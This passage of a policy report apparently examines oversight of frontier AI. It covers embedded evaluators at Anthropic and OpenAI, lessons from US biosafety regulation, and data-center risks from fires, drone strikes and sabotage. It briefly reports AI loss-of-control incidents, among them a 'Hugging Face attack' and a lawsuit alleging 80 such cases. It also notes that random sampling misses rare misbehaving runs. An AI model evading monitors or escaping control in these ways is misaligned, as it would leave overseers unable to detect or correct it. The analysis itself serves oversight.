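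Outside inspectors are also unlikely to catch such rare runs by sampling. There were only six in 141,006, so an inspector who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had a 4 percent chance of finding even one. Inspectors need automated monitoring, or a developer willing to search all its own records.

### Evaluators inside the companies

After these incidents, the companies promised more outside scrutiny. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer with much the same access as its employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same.

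On September 29, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The one-page accord is voluntary and does not specify how to conduct the reviews.

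The companies and the evaluators then argued about who would control the findings. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that as late as October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control, partly because they feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter calling for evaluators to control their findings, have broad access and be safe from retaliation.

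Anthropic went further than its rival in practice. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. The team has six people, with company hardware and desks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto the team's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover.

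OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms of the main arrangements vary a good deal.

| Evaluator and developer | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
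| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine safeguards | Four months; can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower study than METR proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no published results about internal-only models |

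The fourth organization at OpenAI, Goodfire, will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

These terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce, whose pilot was due to start in early December, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

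The blogger thezvi notes a more basic gap in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Two of them can at least report publicly on what OpenAI withheld. Transluce will list the access it asked for and didn't get, and Apollo can say when OpenAI declined to confirm something an employee told it.

Employees may be reluctant to talk to outside assessors, however. In October OpenAI fired three people who had worked on safety. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, employees who saw this happen would have reason to be careful around assessors.

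Outsiders still have no good way to know how much they are missing. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has tested that number, but if it is even roughly right, the public had heard about only a small part of what went wrong at one company.

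### How many inspectors would a program need?

Six evaluators may be too few for one company. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects reading internal documents alone would take most of their time. METR's experience at OpenAI supports his concern. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days there investigating the Hugging Face attack but needed six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of records only on the last visit.

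If each site needs six evaluators, five parallel projects would need 30. All 342 institutions in the Genesis Mission would need more than 2,000, though most do nothing that calls for an inspector. Under shared access, one team could examine the only copy of the model, but someone would also have to monitor how outside performers use it. Divided work is the hardest to inspect because each part may look harmless at its own site. Inspectors have to trace the parts to wherever they are combined.

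Money can pay for some of this. METR says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But trained evaluators are scarce, and their methods are still weak, which extra inspectors wouldn't fix. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from test results beyond the specific settings of the test.

Who pays the evaluators also affects how much others can trust their results. Anthropic directly pays its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI still approves Transluce's staff and decides what they can see. A government that funds the performers could pay the inspectors itself and make their access a condition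 of the contract.

Inspectors also add security risk because more organizations then hold secrets. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

An evaluator who works with several developers is a more valuable target, as the data supplier Mercor was. Anthropic withholds its model architecture from METR partly because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. It also keeps the embedded team's work from METR staff who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

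The companies and evaluators have also discussed barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets, but it would require more evaluators, who are scarce, and no inspector would see inside two developers at once and notice a problem they share. A single project could show its inspectors everything, because it would have no domestic rival to hide its methods from. But the government running the project would also choose the inspectors and could classify what they found.

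## What does biosafety oversight of many laboratories show?

The United States has funded and tried to oversee dangerous biological research at many sites for about 50 years. Universities, companies, hospitals and government laboratories all handle anthrax, Ebola and other pathogens. The government publishes counts of sites, inspections and accidents, and nobody has comparable counts for AI. Federal oversight of this research has also failed in ways that an AI program with many performers could repeat.

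### Who checks what

Most US biosafety rules are conditions of federal funding. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*, no overarching federal law covers laboratory safety, and only the Federal Select Agent Program has rules backed by legal penalties.

The closest check on laboratory work comes from an institutional biosafety committee, which a university or company appoints to review its own researchers' experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research, requires one at any institution where it supports work with engineered DNA or RNA. The committee needs at least five members, including two from outside the institution. Institutions usually have 30 days to report serious accidents and violations, but they must report immediately if someone may have been exposed to a pathogen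 in a high-containment laboratory (NIH, 2026).

These rules cover only genetic engineering, so they don't apply to a laboratory that grows ordinary tuberculosis bacteria, which aren't on the Select Agent Program's list either. In August 2026 NIH proposed extending the committees' work to all research with biohazards, and the comment period closed on October 19. Each institution would also have to send NIH a written assurance that it complies, which NIH would approve for four years at a time. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) says the change would cut red tape for low-risk research.

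The Federal Select Agent Program regulates work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, which it keeps on a list, regardless of who funds the work. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the program. An institution must register and pass an inspection before it can acquire anything on the list, and the FBI runs a records check on everyone who will have access. Transfers between institutions need advance approval.

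Agencies that fund research also review proposals for work that could make a pathogen more dangerous. The government rewrote this part of the system in July 2026.

| Check | Who does it | What it covers | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety committee | The institution's own panel | Genetic engineering at institutions NIH supports | Reject or change an experiment |
| Select Agent Program | CDC and the Department of Agriculture | Listed pathogens and toxins, whoever pays | Suspend or revoke registration, or refer a case for fines or criminal investigation |
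| Funding review | The funding agency and, for the riskiest proposals, a central review body | Federally funded work that could make a pathogen more dangerous | Refuse or withdraw money |

### What the Select Agent Program counts

The Federal Select Agent Program (2025) reports that it had 230 registered institutions and 8,902 people with approved access at the end of 2024. More than a third of the institutions were academic. Inspectors made 196 visits that year, enough to see most sites about once, though some had more than one visit. In 2025 inspectors took an average of 19 working days to issue a final report. The program supervises its institutions far more closely than the Defense Department supervises the contractors who hold its unclassified files.

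Laboratories reported nine losses and no thefts in 2024. One laboratory found its missing material, and the other eight losses resulted from poor records, such as failing to note that someone had used or destroyed a sample.

They also reported 273 releases, a broad category that includes any incident that exposes a worker, such as a needle prick, a bite from an infected animal or a spill outside a safety cabinet. None of the 273 made anyone ill. The program says that since it began in 2003, work in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among staff and no reported illness in the general public.

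The registered institutions filed 83 of these reports, about one for every three institutions. The other 190 came from unregistered laboratories, most of which test samples from patients or animals and learn only afterward that they handled something on the list. A worker who doesn't know that a sample contains the bacteria that cause brucellosis has no reason to handle it inside a safety cabinet. The unregistered laboratories gave medical monitoring or treatment to 876 people, compared with 69 at the registered sites.

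These figures depend on laboratories reporting their own accidents, so the true numbers are probably higher. But the program knows how many institutions are registered, so it can compute a rate of reported accidents, which nobody can yet do for AI.

### Live anthrax in samples labeled dead

Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, used to grow anthrax spores, kill them with radiation and send them to other laboratories for developing and checking equipment that detects biological attacks. Killed spores fall outside most select agent rules, so recipients could handle them without the usual precautions.

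In May 2015 a private company in Maryland grew live anthrax from one of these samples and told CDC. Investigators then found that Dugway had been sending out live spores for about a decade. They kept finding more recipients as they traced samples that the first laboratories had passed on, and by September they had identified nearly 200 laboratories in all 50 states and nine foreign countries. Some workers took antibiotics as a precaution, and nobody is known to have fallen ill.

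The Defense Department's review that July found live spores in 17 of the 33 batches that Dugway still had. It attributed this more to the irradiation method than to any single mistake. Scientists had no agreed standard for how much radiation was enough to kill the spores, and the department's laboratories used different procedures. Dugway also tested only a small part of each batch for survivors, and did so soon after irradiation, when damaged spores might not yet have recovered enough to grow.

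Testing a small part of a batch misses rare survivors most of the time. Suppose ten live spores remain in a batch and a laboratory tests 5 percent of it. Each spore has a 95 percent chance of being in the untested part, so the test misses all ten with probability 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. Even with 50 survivors, the batch would pass about 8 percent of the time. A laboratory that ships many batches will therefore eventually send out live spores, even though every batch passed its test.

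An Army investigation later criticized a complacent attitude among Dugway's leaders but found no individual directly responsible for the shipments.

Nearly 200 laboratories relied on one supplier's assurance that the samples were safe, and the number of recipients multiplied the consequences of its error. But one recipient ran its own test, which revealed a problem that official inspections had missed for years. An AI program would face a similar risk if one performer declared a model or dataset harmless and passed it to the rest. Testing by the other performers might catch such an error, provided they had a reason to test what they received.

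The Defense Department could at least tell the laboratories to destroy or return their samples, but nobody can do the same with model weights once they are public.

### A condition nobody enforced in Wuhan

In 2014 NIH gave a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, to study bat coronaviruses that might infect people. EcoHealth passed about $600,000 of it to the Wuhan Institute of Virology through subawards, the research equivalent of subcontracts.

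Some of the work involved combining parts of different viruses. NIH decided that these experiments did not need its parent department's special review of research that could create a pandemic pathogen. However, it required EcoHealth to stop an experiment and tell NIH immediately if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original.

A January 2023 audit by the department's inspector general examined how this worked. EcoHealth's report on the fifth year of the grant was due in September 2019 but arrived in August 2021, and NIH had done little to follow up. The report described an experiment in which mice infected with a modified virus became sicker than mice infected with the original. NIH said EcoHealth should have reported this result immediately. EcoHealth replied that it had already described the result in an earlier report and that the condition didn't apply.

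The auditors concluded that NIH had seen the potential risks but had not monitored the research effectively or acted in time. When NIH finally asked for the Wuhan laboratory's notebooks and electronic files in late 2021, EcoHealth couldn't get them. NIH had no contract of its own with the laboratory, so it had little direct leverage. The audit also found that NIH had broken its own rules by terminating the grant in April 2020 without giving a valid reason.

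None of this establishes how the COVID-19 pandemic began. NIH says the viruses in these experiments were too different from the COVID-19 virus to have become it. The government has since barred both organizations from federal funding, the institute for ten years and EcoHealth for five.

NIH also now requires foreign subrecipients to give the main grantee copies of laboratory notebooks and data at least once a year. In May 2025 it announced that it would stop issuing new grants with foreign subawards until it had a system linking it directly to each foreign recipient.

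NIH passed its safety condition down to a subrecipient, much as the Defense Department does with its security requirements. The condition was sensible, but it relied on the experimenters to report their own results through an intermediary that wanted the grant to continue. A government that attached a similar condition to an AI award, such as a requirement to stop work if a model showed unexpected hacking skills, would need access to the performer's test records.

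### What the Government Accountability Office found

GAO has described weaknesses in this system since well before the Wuhan case. In 2009 it reported that high-containment laboratories had multiplied and that no federal agency was responsible for tracking how many there were. It recommended putting a single entity in charge of evaluating them as a whole.

In 2016, after Dugway, GAO looked at how often laboratories had failed to kill pathogens that they believed dead. The Select Agent Program knew of 10 such incidents between 2003 and 2015, and GAO found 11 more. The program's reporting form had no question about failed inactivation, so the program could not easily identify these cases, and the laboratories had not necessarily hidden them.

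A year later GAO found that the program was not fully independent, because CDC and the Department of Agriculture both run laboratories that it regulates. The agencies had taken steps to limit this conflict of interest, such as having one inspect the other's laboratories. GAO also said that the program had never formally assessed which activities carried the highest risk, so it could not target its inspections at them. Some laboratories complained that inspectors spent too long on inventories of vials. Counting vials is a good way to detect theft, but it wouldn't have revealed the problem at Dugway, where the spores were still alive even though the records were in order.

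Federal biosafety rules mostly don't cover privately funded research. The Select Agent Program covers it if it involves a listed pathogen, but federal policies and guidance generally do not, according to the Congressional Research Service. A company could therefore use its own money to make an unlisted virus more transmissible without any federal review of whether it should.

### Rewriting the rules, 2024 to 2026

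In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a policy for research that could be misused or create a pandemic pathogen. The policy combined a list of pathogens with a list of worrying experimental results. Under the accompanying guidance, research in the more dangerous of two categories also went to a multidisciplinary review at department level.

The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that halted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that gives a pathogen harmful new properties, until the government wrote a new policy, which was due within 120 days. According to a summary by the University of Maine, NIH ended support for such projects in countries of concern or without adequate oversight, and suspended the rest.

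Huxiu reports that 40 projects were suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the other suspended projects studied antibodies and had no direct connection to pathogens.

The replacement came more than ten months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, drops the list of pathogens. It forbids federal funding for any experiment likely to produce one of seven results with serious consequences for society, such as making an organism more transmissible, helping it evade immunity or reviving an extinct one.

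A virologist who wants federal money to study how bird flu attaches to human cells must first decide whether her work is, or could become, dangerous gain-of-function research, and sign a statement of her decision. An official at her university certifies the application. If the virologist answers no, the funding agency reviews her statement, and a new central review body may pick it for audit.

If the researcher says her project could be dangerous, a panel of at least five experts at her university helps her weigh the risks and benefits. If the agency still wants to fund the project, the panel helps write a plan for following the rules, and the central body aims to make a recommendation within 90 days. The panel then checks the project at least once a year. If the experiment unexpectedly produces a forbidden result, the researcher must stop and report it within 24 hours.

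The central body may audit up to 25 percent of the statements that report no danger each year, so a false one has at least a 75 percent chance of not being randomly audited. But a violator can lose current funding and be barred from federal life sciences money for up to five years. A false certification could also lead to a case under the False Claims Act, the law the Justice Department used against defense contractors.

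The oversight system still relies first on the judgment of the researcher seeking the grant, and then on colleagues whose university also benefits from it. Relying on the researcher may be unavoidable, because she understands the experiment best.

Experts disagree sharply about the change from a list to a judgment of risk. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson welcomed it, arguing in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that no list could cover everything biologists might try. But Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, told reporters that the policy could prove both too loose and too strict, according to Huxiu. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy's purpose is to discourage all research on infectious disease. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports fears that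 the policy will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

A list is easy to follow but also easy to evade. A standard based on consequences covers new dangers but leaves a careful scientist unsure whether her project is legal. The government's repealed export control on model weights relied on the amount of training computation, which was clear but only a rough guide to what a model can do. A rule based on dangerous abilities would track the risk better, but the performers would argue about which abilities count.

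The policy is not yet fully in effect. One passage gives agencies 120 days to publish detailed guidance, and another gives them 180. On the shorter schedule, the guidance was due on November 17, 2026, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their panels. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* says suspended projects will stay paused until NIH sets its own requirements. Some laboratories have therefore been unable to work for about a year and a half while officials decided on the rules.

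The policy also does not close the gap for privately funded research. Universities and companies that receive federal life sciences funding must report risky work that others pay for, but institutions with no federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. According to the policy, stopping all such research would take a new law. Jones Day (2026) reports that, as of November 17, an interagency working group was still due to explore the options.

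### Would a single agency do better?

Some biosafety specialists have proposed a national biosafety and biosecurity agency that would take over duties now divided among CDC, NIH, the Department of Agriculture and others. Because the agency would not fund research or run laboratories, it would not have the conflict of interest that GAO described. Britain has a similar agency, the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates all kinds of workplaces, including laboratories.

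A narrower proposal is the Risky Research Review Act, which Senator Rand Paul introduced in 2024 and again in 2025. It would create an independent nine-member board that could block federal funding for high-risk biological research. The July policy adopts part of the idea by sending the riskiest proposals to one central body. But that body only makes recommendations, and it was set up by the agencies whose proposals it reviews.

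Paul's board would have binding power but only over federal money, so privately funded research would still escape review. A full agency could cover everyone if Congress gave it the authority. It would also add another layer of approval, and a mistake or political pressure at the top would affect every laboratory. An agency wouldn't have prevented Dugway's failure unless its staff knew more about killing spores than the Army's own scientists did.

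### Which lessons carry over to AI

The most useful practice to copy is registration before access. The Select Agent Program decides who may hold a dangerous pathogen, inspects the site first and keeps a list of everyone with access. A government could do the same for frontier weights, and would have far fewer than 230 sites to oversee. If performers also had to report incidents to one office, the experience with failed inactivation suggests that the reporting form would have to ask about each known kind of failure.

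The private-funding gap would matter more in AI. The government pays for much of the country's pathogen research, so grant conditions apply to most of it. Private companies pay for most frontier AI, and they could refuse government money if the conditions were too strict. Only a law that applies regardless of funding, as the select agent rules do, would cover them.

AI performers could be in a similar position to the diagnostic laboratories. Developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it, so a performer might have a dangerous model before anyone registered it. Rules that apply only to models already known to be dangerous would miss that period. The July policy doesn't restrict purely computational research unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved, so its ban wouldn't otherwise cover an AI model that could design a more dangerous virus until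 someone proposed to make the virus.

Controls on physical samples work poorly for model weights. Someone has to store a pathogen in a freezer, grow it and ship it. The Select Agent Program approved 231 transfers in 2024 and could check each one against an inventory. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. The thief can also send the copy abroad in hours, and it will work as well as the original. The closest substitutes are limits on who can read the file and monitoring of large transfers.

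The FBI's records checks are also too weak for the purpose, because a spy with a clean record would pass. In 2024, 18 people failed the checks, mostly because they had criminal convictions or were in the country illegally.

Pathogens are in some respects harder to control than model weights. A tiny stolen sample can grow into any amount, and an escaped virus can spread on its own, while a stolen model needs expensive chips and someone to run it. Many listed pathogens also occur in nature. Anthrax lives in soil, so securing every laboratory's supply wouldn't eliminate it. Frontier weights exist only where someone has trained or copied them, so guarding the few original copies is more worthwhile.

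Biology is also coming to depend less on samples, because a laboratory can order synthetic DNA and build some viruses from a published genetic sequence. The government has responded by putting part of the burden on suppliers. Under guidance that NIH issued on November 13, 2026, laboratories with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from companies that follow a national screening policy, starting in July 2027, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*. These companies are easier to check because there are far fewer of them than laboratories. The nearest equivalent in AI would be the cloud companies that rent out the chips a thief needs to run a large model, though a state with its own data centers wouldn't need to rent chips.

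## Does spreading the work protect it from sabotage and accidents?

Keeping the original copies of the weights at a few guarded sites makes them harder to steal, but a fire, a drone attack or a saboteur at one of those sites could stop the whole program. Adding sites reduces that danger but gives thieves more places to try.

### Loss against theft

Suppose each site has a 20 percent chance of going out of action in a given year, each complete copy of the weights has a 5 percent chance of being stolen, and the risks are independent. Both numbers are invented. If three sites each hold a copy and can do the whole job, the chance that all three go out of action is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. By the leak formula, the chance that at least one copy is stolen rises from 5 percent to 14 percent.

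There may also be a 5 percent chance that a shared cause, such as a fault in software they all run, disables every site at once. The chance of losing all three then becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008, or 5.8 percent. Engineers call it a correlated failure when supposedly independent units fail together from one cause. Adding more sites cannot bring the chance of losing them all below 5 percent.

| Complete sites | All fail, independent risks only | All fail, with the shared cause | At least one copy stolen |
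|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% | 5% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.8% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.8% | 14.3% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 5.2% | 18.5% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.0% | 22.6% |

With the shared cause, a second site is worth adding unless theft would be more than three times as bad as total loss. A third is worth adding only if total loss would be at least 1.5 times as bad as theft, and a fourth only if it would be seven times as bad. Total loss usually means a delay, whereas nobody can undo a theft, so more than two or three complete sites are hard to justify on these numbers.

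A program can avoid losing the model without a second full site. The weights fill a few terabytes, so it can lock a spare copy in a vault, perhaps split so that any two of three custodians can restore it. But if the only data center burns down, the program has no chips to run the copy on.

### Divided work can be more fragile than a single site

Parallel projects gain this protection because each one can carry on alone, but divided work may need every part. If one site doing everything has a 20 percent chance of failing, and three performers who depend on each other's parts each independently have the same chance, the divided program has a 49 percent chance of stopping (1 − 0.8³). With ten essential parts, the chance is 89 percent.

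The program could give each of the three parts to two performers. That lowers the chance of a stoppage to 12 percent, but it requires six performers and puts each secret in two places.

The danger also depends on when a performer is lost. If a fire destroys a company that has already delivered its training data, the project can continue, provided somebody kept the files. The performer that runs the computing cluster is a single point of failure for as long as training lasts. Under shared access, the body that holds the model is a single point of failure for everyone who uses it.

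### Fires and power failures

It is fair to treat most accidents as independent, because a fire in one building rarely affects another in a different city. The Energy Incident Register, a public database, had recorded eight data-center fires and power failures worldwide in 2024, 20 in 2025 and 19 so far in 2026, according to ServerNews' *С 2024 года количество пожаров и отключений электропитания ЦОД выросло*. The world has thousands of data centers, so 20 percent a year is far too high a rate for accidents, even if most go unrecorded.

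Many of these accidents start in backup power equipment. Of 93 incidents going back to 2010, published accounts named the equipment involved in only 40. Battery rooms and uninterruptible power supplies accounted for 22 of those, and backup generators for 15.

In September 2025 a battery fire at a South Korean government data center took more than 600 systems offline. It also destroyed 858 terabytes of officials' files, which had no backup elsewhere because there was so much data. A frontier model is small by comparison, so its size would not prevent a program from keeping backups at other sites.

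Software faults spread much further than physical damage. In October 2025 a fault in one group of Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in Virginia disrupted banks, games and messaging services around the world for about 15 hours, even though the buildings were undamaged.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, designs its network to survive the loss of a site. It divides each region into at least three "availability zones" that are physically separate but within 100 kilometers of one another, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). If one data center fails, others take over its work, so the design is suited to handling fires and power cuts.

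In early March 2026 Iran launched drones at Gulf states in retaliation for American and Israeli attacks. Drones hit two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near one in Bahrain and damaged it. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and the water used to put out the fires caused more damage. AP first assessed that the disruption appeared localized and limited.

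That assessment was too optimistic. In April a second zone in Bahrain went down and took the whole region offline. On September 15 AWS said it could not recover data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones, according to Markovic (2026), *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*. The damage in Bahrain covered several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its backups to withstand. The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reported that around that time more than 130 computing services were still disrupted in the Emirates and 140 in Bahrain, and that AWS had restored five in each.

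Most customers had already moved to other regions, using backups or copying data they could still reach. Copies in another part of the world protected them, but copies in a nearby zone often didn't.

A war makes failures correlated even when every site has its own buildings and power. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance of war, and that in a war the enemy has an 80 percent chance of knocking out each site. Each site then has a 20 percent chance of loss overall, as in the first example. But the chance of losing all three is 0.25 × 0.8³, or 12.8 percent, which is 16 times what it would be if the risks were independent.

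Greater distances between sites may not help if the attacker is targeting one company. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck data centers of the Russian technology company Yandex in three cities, Sasovo, Vladimir and Kaluga. The table lists these attacks alongside the accidents and one much weaker attack.

| Event | Damage | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Battery fire, South Korea, September 2025 | More than 600 government systems offline, 858 terabytes lost | Weeks to months |
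| AWS software fault, Virginia, October 2025 | Services disrupted worldwide | About 15 hours |
| Iranian drones, AWS sites in the Gulf, March and April 2026 | Bahrain region and much of the Emirati one offline | Mostly still offline after six months, with some data lost for good |
| Ukrainian drones, Yandex, October 2026 | Email, payments and navigation disrupted at sites housing three supercomputers | Export restrictions make the chips hard to replace |
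| Activists with acid-filled balloons, Amsterdam building site | None, according to the developer | No delay |

Mint's *Decoded* describes the Yandex strikes, and 24tv.ua's *Напад на центр обробки даних Microsoft* describes the Amsterdam attack, in which activists threw dozens of balloons over a fence, hoping the contents would eat away the foundations. Amateurs can evidently find a data center, though these activists were unable to damage it.

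### Suppliers that every performer shares

Performers with separate buildings usually buy from the same few companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had more than 60 percent of the world's cloud infrastructure market in 2025. If three performers each pick one of three equally popular cloud companies without coordinating, the chance that they all pick different ones is only 22 percent.

Chip supply is even more concentrated. No rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), and most advanced AI chips are made and packaged in Taiwan. Performers abroad also share a dependence on American export rules. The two leading Emirati computing companies, G42 and Core42, can buy advanced chips without a license only until April 6, 2027, unless the US government decides otherwise.

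Some of the parts that performers share are obscure. A baseboard management controller is a small chip that monitors a server's temperature, power and memory, and keeps working when the server is off. Harris and Harris report that one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70 percent of them. Whoever controls this chip can access the software that starts the server, so a flaw or hidden back door in ASPEED's chips could affect most performers at once. The Harrises also say that the overwhelming majority of the transformer substations that data centers need contain Chinese-made parts that saboteurs could exploit.

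Shared suppliers slow recovery too. Many critical data-center components are on back order for years, so several performers damaged in one attack would compete for the same replacements.

Performers also share software, such as LiteLLM, the library through which hackers reached Mercor. Performers in a government program share a funder as well, so a budget cut or policy change affects them all at once. A faction that controlled the funder could stop them all.

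A government can make performers somewhat less likely to fail together by requiring them to use different clouds, chips and power equipment. Harris and Harris recommend such a rule for management controllers. A diversity requirement would cost more and would do nothing about a shortage of Taiwanese chips.

### The argument that a single project invites sabotage

The Gulf strikes were part of a wider war, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a race for the most powerful AI could itself provoke attacks. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data supplier Scale AI.

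Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals would rather sabotage than wait if one state tried to be the only one with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If that state loses control of its AI, every other country is in danger, and if it keeps control, it could dominate them. They also argue that sabotage is much easier than defense, and that once every state understands this, none will dare to try for a monopoly. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

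They expect sabotage to escalate in steps. A rival would begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then openly launch cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power. Missile strikes would come later, and threats against targets unrelated to AI would come last.

They use this argument against the Manhattan Project proposal. Satellites could easily spot a vast compound in the desert, and China would not wait for it to succeed. Burying the data center would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be exposed to insiders and hackers.

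MAIM doesn't quite support spreading the work, because it depends on each side being able to disable the other's project. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to agree not to fortify their data centers, and they compare this agreement to the 1972 treaty that limited missile defenses. By the same logic, a program spread across too many sites to disable would upset the balance, and a rival might attack before it was finished.

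There are several objections to the theory:

- A threat deters only if the other side knows about it. Covert sabotage works best when the victim blames bad luck, so it may slow a project without discouraging anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make their readiness to attack common knowledge, which would probably make the victims more watchful.
- A rival would have to know when a project had become dangerous. Satellites can count buildings but can't see a new training method. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is following the rules.
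- Destroying a data center only buys time, since the staff still know how to build the model and may have a copy of the weights.

The last objection is weaker if leads are short. Harris and Harris toured a data center with former special forces soldiers, one of whom thought that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. The site's security chief said repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. Epoch AI measured a lag of only four months between the best closed and open models, so one such attack on a leader's only site could end its lead. If the leader had three similar sites, the same attack would take out a third of its computing power.

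Theft could also make sabotage more attractive. National security professionals told the Harrises that China might wait until an American laboratory was close to superintelligence, copy what it needed, and only then begin disrupting the laboratory in ways it could deny. The Harrises want the opposite of MAIM's mutual vulnerability. They would make data centers hard enough to attack that an attacker would leave traces, so that the United States could credibly threaten to retaliate.

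So far MAIM is a prediction. The known strikes on data centers happened during wars already under way, and there is no public evidence that anyone has attacked one to prevent superintelligence.

### Would a rival fear several projects less?

Forethought also thinks that centralizing American work might provoke China to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan. But a blockade would cut off chips whether one performer did the work or five did.

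Several companies competing for ordinary customers probably look less threatening than a national project, but China may see little difference if the government pays those companies to reach superintelligence before it does. Separate ownership did not stop Iran from naming companies as possible targets. In March its Revolutionary Guard published a list of 18, including American technology firms and G42, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

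Spreading a program across many sites makes it harder to stop, because an attacker has to disable all of them, but it adds little to the cost of an attack. At the Harrises' price, attacking ten sites would cost less than $200,000, while building one costs about $2 billion. The harder part is getting ten teams into position undetected and striking every site at once, before the remaining sites tighten their defenses. One of the soldiers said cheap additions could block the simplest version of the attack, so protecting existing sites may be a better use of money than building more.

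An attacker who only wants to frighten investors needs far fewer hits. Doug Madory of the security company Infoblox compared data centers to ships in the Strait of Hormuz and told The Wall Street Journal that "if you hit two, you scare the others off." In the Gulf, insurance costs have risen sharply, and OpenAI had not signed a lease for its planned space in an Emirati complex. But work on more than $100 billion of AI projects there has generally continued, according to EnterpriseAM.

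The Emirates have nevertheless begun to favor more sites. They had planned a single campus of 26 square kilometers that would use five gigawatts. Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that officials were revising the plan, and four of them said it would probably become a network of data centers across the country (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). Officials were also considering air defenses and underground buildings, with the most sensitive data inside mountains. The revised plan isn't final, and G42, which leads the project, says work is progressing as planned.

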